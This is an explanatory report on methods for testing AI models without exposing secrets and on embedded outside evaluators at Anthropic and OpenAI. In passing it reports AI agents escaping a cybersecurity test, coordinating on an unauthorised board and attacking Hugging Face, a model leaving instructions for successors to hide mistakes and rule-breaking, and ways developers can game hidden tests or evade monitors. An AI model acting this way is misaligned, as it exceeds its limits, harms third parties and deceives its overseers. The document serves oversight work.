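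Both sides had real secrets to protect this time. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, in which staff from Anthropic and the UK institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. That trial also revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini pilot fell short of the full design. Gemini relies on proprietary functions that Google found too difficult to replace for the project, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confine all of it to an allow-list, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

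The choice of cloud adds to the problem. An enclave is supposed to protect customers from the company that owns the computer, but here that company was Google, which wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The pilot protects the prompts from accidentally leaking into training data better than an ordinary API does, but its protection is weaker if Google is determined to read them. Using another company's cloud would help, if Google were willing to send its encrypted weights there.

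The technical report gives no scores, so it doesn't show how safe Gemini is. It estimates that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, based on a figure from NVIDIA, which makes the processor. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards, which might at least save each new pair of organisations from negotiating everything again.

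### What an enclave costs without a graphics processor

Schnabl and colleagues built their 2025 prototype on Amazon's enclaves and had to use ordinary processors. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public language model. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

They report that running the model in the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics processor, but by their own prices it costs about 48 times as much ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12). The 21.7 figure matches the $2.61 they paid to run the model on ordinary processors without an enclave. The Gemini pilot used a graphics processor with enclave support, so this expense matters less than it did in 2025.

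If a model is too large for the available hardware, the protocol allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and treat the result as an approximation for the full model. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed Llama got 51.4% right and the full version 58.9%. Part of the gap came from a difference in how much text each version could handle. Even so, a buyer would want to know which version produced the score.

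Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that nobody has to trust any single manufacturer. This makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose there are three makes of enclave, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the parties accept a result only when all three agree, a forger needs a flaw in every one, and the chance of that is 1 in 8,000. A thief needs a flaw in only one, and the chance of that is about 14%.

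### Proving a score with mathematics

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to audit models without relying on a special chip or a third party.

The developer first publishes a *commitment* to its weights and training data, such as their hashes. It can't swap either later, because the new hash wouldn't match. It also publishes a proof that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation that uses them, such as the model's score on a test. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof, which anyone can check, that the calculation used the committed model.

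To make a proof, the software turns each step of the calculation into equations over whole numbers, then shows that the developer has hidden values that satisfy them all. Neural networks normally use fractions, so the researchers had to scale and round them. Rounding down instead of to the nearest whole number lowered the accuracy of some models by about 10 or 11 percentage points.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but making one is slow. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, it took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes to prove a single training step on one image, depending on the precision. The other system was a small film recommender. The cost of a complete audit varied enormously with the question:

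| Question | System | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film lower than it should? (accurate to 5 percentage points) | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same question, accurate to 1 point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| Do any of the 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | Flower classifier | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | Film recommender | $8,456 |

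Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison favors their method because the $13 million includes accountants' work, while the $8,456 covers only computing.

These models are tiny compared with modern language models. Even Llama 3.1 8B has more than 2,000 times as many weights as MobileNet v2. Proof-generating software may well have improved since 2024, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still considered the approach orders of magnitude slower than an enclave.

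The developer also has to see the test to run it, and greater speed wouldn't change that. Bucknall and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits on these grounds. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a way to hide the auditor's questions from the provider. The provider commits to a database, and the auditor uses *private information retrieval*, a technique for fetching an entry without the owner learning which one. This should work best for a system with a limited list of possible inputs, such as a credit-scoring model with a few multiple-choice fields. A chatbot is a harder case because nobody could list in advance everything a person might type.

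### An old audit becomes a reusable test

Hiding the test is easier if the developer is willing to hand over the model. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted organisation keep a secret test and run it on any model developers submit. They were frustrated that auditors often spend months on one system and then throw their work away.

Their example began with an audit of RoBERTa, a family of older language models, by IQT Labs, a research group with ties to American national security agencies. Part of the audit checked whether the models recognised people's names equally well across languages. Chadda and colleagues suspect that poor name recognition caused Facebook's past failure to flag terrorist propaganda in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili, though they couldn't confirm this without access to Facebook's systems.

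They turned this part of the audit into an automatic test. A developer uploads a model, the organisation's server runs it on the hidden names, and the developer gets a report of overall results. The published example compares three models but doesn't set a pass mark, because an acceptable error rate depends on how someone plans to use the model. A developer might learn that its model does badly on Somali names without learning which ones it missed. Chadda and colleagues accept this because they want developers to fix the underlying weakness instead of training on the failed examples.

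The four approaches protect different things:

| Approach | Models tested | Does the developer see the test? | What the tester learns about the model | Who or what the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | MobileNet v2, small film recommender | Yes | Its architecture | Standard cryptography |
| Enclave without a graphics processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | No | A hash of its weights | Amazon |
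| Enclave with a graphics processor (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No, if the uninspected code is harmless | Some of its code | Google, Intel and NVIDIA |
| Evaluation authority (Chadda and colleagues) | Public language models | No | Potentially everything | The authority |

An evaluation authority could use an enclave to test a model without seeing it, but it would still have to decide how much to reveal about the results.

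### How scores leak a hidden test

Every score reveals a little about the test. Suppose a developer knows the 200 yes-or-no questions in a test but not the correct answers. It submits one set of answers, changes a single answer, then submits again. If the score rises by half a percentage point, the new answer is right. By repeating this for each question, the developer can work out the complete answer key in at most 201 submissions.

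Hiding the questions makes this harder but doesn't stop it. A developer could submit a version of its model that refuses any question containing the word "chlorine". If the score falls by 4 points, at least eight of the 200 questions contain that word, and the developer knows what to train on. An enclave can't prevent this, because both parties agreed to release the score.

An honest developer can also get a misleading score by testing too many versions of a model. Suppose it submits 27 versions to a 200-question test, and each would get 70% of such questions right in the long run. Chance moves each score by about 3 points, so if the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 27 will score about 76% or 77% on average. Publishing only that score would exaggerate the model's ability by more than 6 points, even though the developer has learned nothing about the questions. The exaggeration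 would be smaller if the versions tended to fail the same questions.

Trask and colleagues mention that one leading developer privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published the best one's score.

An authority can limit these leaks by restricting the number of submissions and rounding the scores. Rounding to the nearest 5 points will usually hide the effect of changing a single answer, but it will also usually hide a small real improvement. The authority can also publish the result of every submission, which removes the benefit of picking the best. Publishing every result costs almost nothing, and an enclave could help by signing a numbered record of each run. The authority will eventually need new questions, but a working enclave delays that expense because prompts like AVERI's can remain secret after their first use.

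### A valid proof and a doubtful score

Suppose a developer has a valid proof that a model with a particular hash scored 95% on a hidden safety test. A hospital considering buying the developer's chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot uses that model.

The proof alone doesn't show whether the hospital is using the model that was tested. The developer may have updated the model since the test, or it may have submitted a cautious version for testing and sold one that complies with more requests. As a first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing else about the model. But the hospital would have to trust the developer to use the numbers honestly.

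Schnabl and colleagues offer a stronger solution. The auditor's enclave publishes the model's hash and score in a public log. To deploy the model, the developer loads it into another enclave, which checks the hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then carries an attestation linking it to the audited model. This would also catch an accidental mix-up between two versions. But every customer's question has to go through an enclave, and any change to the weights requires a new audit. The Gemini pilot didn't include this step, and its design has the operator shut the enclave down after the test.

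Next, the hospital should ask whether the test was any good, because an enclave would certify a score on a poor test too. MLCommons warns about its own benchmark: "performing well on the benchmark does not mean that your model is safe". Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, which real users' requests often aren't.

Secrecy can also make errors in a test harder to find. The three teams in the 2024 government pilot needed each other's code and transcripts to explain Singapore's low maths score. If an enclave had released only the total, everyone would have had a cryptographically verified score that was wrong. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff could read the model's answers but Google couldn't, so it had no chance to point out a grading mistake. To catch such errors, a third party could recheck a random sample, or the evaluator could release a few items after the test and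 replace them. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest accrediting evaluators, so that the public doesn't have to judge a test it can't see.

Finally, the method is much better suited to a fixed list of questions than to elicitation, where testers may change their code dozens of times and both sides would have to approve each change. Testing agents that need web access would require weakening the enclave's defences.

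Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of dangerous cyber capabilities safer, because a model that tampered with its own software would change the hash and halt the run. But they also write that the enclave takes the hash as each layer of software loads, so a model that altered a program already in memory might not halt the run. This protection would therefore need some way to keep checking the software during the test.

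## Independent evaluators and the terms on which companies admit them

A secure enclave lets outsiders test a model without seeing it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying a much more open arrangement, embedding outside evaluators in the company with desks, company computers and internal documents. These evaluators can study things that test scores don't show, such as what the company rewarded during training and whether its monitoring works. But the company chooses whom to admit, and the evaluators' rights depend on what they can negotiate.

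### What independence consists of

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others, so it helps to take the parts separately:

| Part | An evaluator has it if |
|---|---|
| Money | Its pay doesn't depend on the findings, and it could survive losing this client |
| Choice of questions | It decides what to investigate and can follow up a surprise |
| Access | It can see what it needs, including things the company would rather not show |
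| Editorial control | It decides what the report concludes, and the company can remove only narrow kinds of secret |
| Ability to continue | An unwelcome report doesn't cost it its funding or its next assessment |

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offered to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and never made payment depend on the results. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but testers had to submit their papers to OpenAI for written approval. One contract excerpt counts both the tester's own work and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information, so a tester whose paper OpenAI had blocked would have had trouble telling anyone which clause allowed it.

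OpenAI says it reviewed papers for confidentiality and accuracy, and lists several that were published afterward. One was a report on GPT-5 by METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. The approval rule therefore didn't stop all publication, but it meant readers couldn't tell whether a published report was the one the tester had wanted to write.

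An evaluator that refuses payment can still have financial ties to the companies it evaluates. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Like any outside evaluator, it depends more on access to unreleased models than on financial support.

### The minimum conditions of September 2026

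On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter on how companies should treat embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Companies should use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control. No payment may depend on the findings.
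- They should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and it must do so within a time limit.
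- Companies shouldn't retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for example by suing it, and the evaluator's funding should survive such a conclusion.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Others come from organisations that want to do the embedding, such as the chief executive of Transluce, the nonprofit behind Docent, and a member of METR's policy staff. All signed in a personal capacity, but the letter is partly a list of what evaluators would like from the companies that host them. That's no reason to dismiss it. A condition such as access to the board would mostly just cause the company some embarrassment, and it's hard to see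 how an audit could be worth much without it.

The letter also points to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of an outside evaluation. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early users. A standard like this helps in negotiation because an evaluator can ask for the usual terms instead of arguing alone for each clause. Evaluators can also use it afterwards to document the conditions they worked under, as Transluce plans to do in its report on OpenAI.

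An *audit card* extends this to every report, whether or not the evaluator got good terms. It is a short, standard summary of who carried out an audit, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. Two teams might both report that they "found no evidence of sabotage", one after four months with the training records and the other after two days with a customer account. Both statements would be true, but only the audit cards would show that the first is much stronger evidence. A card can't improve bad terms, though, and it can't list evidence the evaluators never knew existed.

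### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had briefly admitted outside researchers before anyone signed the letter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

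METR published its account on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. To read 70,000 items in six eight-hour days, three researchers would each have had to get through about eight a minute, before looking at anything else the agents had done.

The team therefore handed much of the reading to AI agents, which it said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. The message counts are probably sound, because a simple program can produce them. METR's conclusion that the attackers seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, and not in stealing the answers, is less certain, because it depends on interpreting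 a huge number of messages correctly, the task at which the agents were weakest.

Mother Jones correctly argues from these admissions that the study was incomplete, but the public would know much less about the attack if OpenAI had written the only account. The more serious weakness was that the team had no right to a third day, let alone a seventh, and got more time only because OpenAI chose to give it.

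### Anthropic's three levels of access

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to admit outside evaluators, but the later negotiations were difficult. Both companies wanted significant control over what the evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more flexible.

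Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result on 15 October. Anthropic is setting up three levels:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, after redactions that the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Highest | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Much the same as the middle level |

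METR is the only evaluator with the highest level of access. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic employees may talk to the six much as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

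Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. The ban on customer data is uncontroversial, and the open letter makes the same exception. Withholding the architecture is harder to justify, since a design choice can affect whether anyone can read a model's reasoning. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports Anthropic's explanation that the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak the design. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues with other Anthropic projects can't see what they find.

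SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it can't publish without permission. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. There are innocent reasons to start small with a new partner, but SecureBio now has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio to a level where it can publish freely. It would be better for Anthropic to give that right at the start and expand access later.

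Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their report. METR has no public authority behind it, so its position depends on its contract and on how bad it would look for Anthropic to remove it.

### Accenture as an evaluator

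On the day of the open letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also evaluate Anthropic's models in-house, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The work will include alignment assessments, tests of safeguards and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

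Accenture also sells Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. Accenture would give tens of thousands of its developers Anthropic's programming tool, which Amodei called the tool's largest deployment ever. The companies would also develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture would have to justify still recommending it to clients.

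This fails the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rule that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. One could argue that Accenture as a whole isn't dependent, because it is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but that argument is weaker for Faculty, whose evaluation work Anthropic is paying for.

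Anthropic defends the deal on the grounds that the work is urgent and that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. It says that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled system, the companies would pay into a fund, and someone else would choose and pay the evaluators. Anthropic could have moved towards this by giving its $1 billion to such a fund, although setting one up would have taken longer than signing a contract.

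ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic promised Accenture's specialists access "comparable to an employee's" and said the details were still being worked out. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. By mid-October, though, Anthropic was describing its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. METR should have the stronger terms, since it has fewer reasons to be lenient with Anthropic.

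Several critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent either, and point to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR answers that it accepts no money from AI companies or the executives who run them. That doesn't address friendships, shared views or the prospect of future jobs, which are harder to disclose and probably common in such a small field.

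### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI started with general rules in September, when it published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal for security flaws, because publishing a way around a safeguard too early helps criminals use it. However, the rule needs a deadline, or a company could delay a report by fixing the problem slowly.

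On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, each with a different job.

Apollo tests whether AI models deceive people or work against their developers. It will send six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training didn't reward the models for *subversion*, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
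2. Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
3. The models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did plan subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims support one another. If the third rests on monitors that read the models' reasoning, it is only as reliable as the fourth, because a clean record would mean little if the models could plan without leaving readable traces. OpenAI has some reason to check, because it found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, left instructions during training telling later versions to hide mistakes and rule-breaking from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions this finding and Apollo's terms, which limit the team to the agreed claims, models and periods.

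METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. METR will be able to query *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, and read records of what the model did. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, after an earlier test of its robustness.

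Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job. The audit could help people decide how much to trust the results OpenAI publishes.

Goodfire's job is the least like an audit. The company makes tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers will use these tools to monitor training runs and fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may help OpenAI a lot, but a firm that helps fix a model is poorly placed to audit it later.

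The three clearest sets of terms can go side by side:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
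| Company's grounds for withholding | Customer data, legal privilege, architecture | Technical difficulty, security, intellectual property | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports | Editorial control, but nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
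| Evaluator's right to comment | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain how they affect its conclusions | Can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR planned to fund its work at Anthropic with its own money. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would offer to pay any assessor, and each could accept or decline.

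The restriction on internal models could be the most damaging term in the table. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish any results about it, even alarming ones. The full findings, including those on the internal model, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce can also take a dispute about access or redactions to that committee. It must first raise the matter with its contact at OpenAI, who can pass it on to executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This is an advantage over the 2025 contracts, under which OpenAI gave or refused permission and the excerpts mention no appeal. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so it can't act as a court or a regulator.

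OpenAI reviews Transluce's proposed staff and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Its protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the latter being one of the remedies that Brundage and colleagues borrowed from accounting. Cooling-off periods are especially important for embedded teams, because someone who spends four months at a company gets to know the people who could offer them a job there, and a critical report could hurt their chances of getting one.

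The timing is another problem for Transluce. Its six weeks end around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment for early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while OpenAI is deciding how much to show it next time.

### The September promise and the November terms

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but OpenAI's November terms don't provide it. Transluce, one of the assessors, says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee, and it has no obvious reason to understate its access. Mother Jones also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

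Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters because a team that has to request documents must know, or guess, that they exist, while an employee who reads the company's chat will come across worries that nobody has written up. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise".

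OpenAI replied that it was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila added that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen. That expectation is plausible, given the plans for a larger assessment with Transluce. The claim about standards isn't quite right. No official standard exists, but AEF-1 was already in use by May, and the open letter had set out minimum conditions for embedding two months before OpenAI announced its terms. OpenAI could have adopted those conditions or explained why it wouldn't.

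The stronger defence of narrow access is that the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the question. For example, Transluce doesn't need every line of code to judge whether a deception test works. This is reasonable if the evaluator decides what it needs, but under these terms OpenAI makes the final decision. Transluce will at least publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

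Mother Jones goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, and it sometimes treats ordinary precautions as suspicious, such as checking who gets to handle unreleased models, which any company would do. But its basic complaint is correct, and it partly applies to Anthropic too, since both companies choose their evaluators. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, an evaluator has to accept some limits or go without access.

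Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the open letter, which asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced that it had accepted much less. It may have been right to accept, because a pilot with published limits is better than nothing and could lead to a better one. But OpenAI now knows, when it bargains with evaluators, that an evaluator may accept less than it has called a minimum.

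The four assessors also have mostly separate jobs, so they will rarely check each other's work. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both will look for misbehaviour in training records. If they examined some of the same records separately and then compared their findings, OpenAI would get something much more like a joint audit at little extra cost. The open letter's condition on disagreement between evaluators would then apply to any differences in their findings.

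### Why evaluators need to describe what is missing

Every arrangement in the table lets the company remove information from the report. What protects the reader is the evaluator's right to say so.

Suppose an evaluator collects ten important pieces of evidence, six alarming and four reassuring, and the company redacts five of the alarming ones as trade secrets. If the reader can't tell that anything was redacted, they will see four reassuring items and one alarming one, and will probably relax. If the evaluator can say that five items are missing, the reader at least knows that the evidence is incomplete. If it can also say that all five pointed towards higher risk, the reader can correct for most of the distortion without learning the secrets.

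The right to comment also discourages unnecessary redactions. A company that deletes an embarrassing but harmless detail has to expect the evaluator to write that the deletion wasn't justified. Anthropic has explicitly accepted that METR may do this. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but without a right to comment, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was following that rule.

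On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

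That reason is hard to apply narrowly here, because almost any detailed evidence of how a company uses AI to do research faster would help a competitor do the same. The case for removing evidence therefore gets stronger as the evidence gets better. Anthropic may be acting in good faith, and publishing such details could make the race between companies worse, but removing them leaves outsiders with the least information where the risk assessment matters most.

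METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and described other redactions where they occur in the text. A right to comment can't achieve much more than this. METR also warned that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, about which both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. Readers can't weigh those interpretations themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement. A second evaluator with the same access could test that judgement, but nobody else had reached METR's level of access at Anthropic.

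A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that an evaluator can still contradict the company that gave it access. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August report and a lot of other unpublished data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR again said publicly that Anthropic had the right to redact the text, and it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

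The most useful result so far from evaluators with deep access to a company is a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. They looked at the same models and much of the same evidence and agreed on the danger, but drew different conclusions about a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. An outsider with only the public report could have questioned the threshold but would have had little evidence either way.

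### Six people and a frontier company

Jacob Krell, who works for the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks METR's team at Anthropic is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established practice. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both men work for companies that find security problems, but Krell's point about volume is easy to check with rough numbers.

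A team of six, the size of Apollo's, could read 25,500 transcripts in four months if each person read 50 a day for about 85 working days. When Anthropic looked for break-ins like those in Irregular's tests, it searched 141,006 runs and found six. A team that read 25,500 of those runs at random would expect to find about one of the six, and would have about a 30% chance of missing all of them. The reading would also leave the team no time to run tests, interview anyone or write a report.

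So embedded teams have to search with AI tools or follow leads from people inside the company. Both methods can work much better than reading at random, but the AI tools made many mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, and leads from staff depend on whom the evaluators may talk to. A small team can still check a specific claim well, but it can't honestly report that nothing else is wrong, so the narrow scope of Apollo's four claims has some advantages.

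The most independent evaluators don't get the most money. Accenture and Anthropic plan to spend at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. If an evaluator with computers and support cost $500,000 a year, that would pay for 800 people, though not all of them would work at Anthropic and some of the money will build capacity for other clients. METR, which refuses payment from AI companies, has six people at Anthropic.

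Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. METR alone is now evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff understand the subject better than almost anyone. More funding could eventually give it some competition. Until then, a blind spot at METR could affect the public's view of both companies. METR's team at Anthropic is separated from the rest of its staff, which makes it harder for colleagues to notice such a blind spot.

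## Conferences between outside experts and company engineers

When evaluators can read only a fraction of a company's records, the engineers who built the system usually know best where to look. *Expert conferencing*, which courts have used for decades, is a structured discussion in which technical experts from each side record what they agree on, what they dispute and why. AI companies and their evaluators talk often but rarely keep such a record.

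### What engineers know

Logs record what a model did in a test but not why people built it that way. In the 2025 exchange, for instance, an outsider reading a file of OpenAI's attacks wouldn't have learned that staff had kept many of them because the attacks had succeeded against OpenAI's own models.

Engineers can also explain failures they already know about. For example, outside experts could see from logs that models reached the internet in Irregular's tests, but not that a misunderstanding with Anthropic had left the machines online.

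A score can also leave out the conditions under which it holds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover all internal use. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts in a test, and an engineer mentions that it runs on only 60% of internal use because some research tools bypass it. If sabotage is equally likely across all internal use, the monitor would catch about 57% of it. The test logs wouldn't show this gap, and the tools that bypass the monitor may not keep logs.

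OpenAI's advice on outside testing asks evaluators to state which claim a test was designed to support, because the harness can change how well a model uses tools or recovers from mistakes. The person who designed the test can often explain this in a sentence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's November agreements list discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers among the resources for assessors. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators also discover their own blind spots through interviews.

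### How a conversation can mislead

A company can influence what an evaluator learns by choosing which engineers the evaluator meets. Suppose 20 engineers worked on a training run and three of them know about a serious fault. An evaluator who interviews five of the 20 at random has about a 60% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the five, the chance could be zero, even without bad intent. For example, a manager asked for helpful people will tend to send those who are proud of the work and explain it well.

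An engineer's remarks in a meeting are also hard to check. The engineer may misremember a date, repeat a rumour, or use a word such as "monitored" more loosely than the evaluator does. If the evaluator publishes a remark and the company denies it, readers have to decide which to believe without seeing any evidence.

Engineers in these conferences are describing their employer's faults to someone who may publish them, and the employer controls their pay and perhaps a large amount of stock. Some will say less than they know, but others may have a grievance and say more than they know, so an evaluator can't assume that the most alarming account is the most honest one.

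### Approved employees and staff attestation

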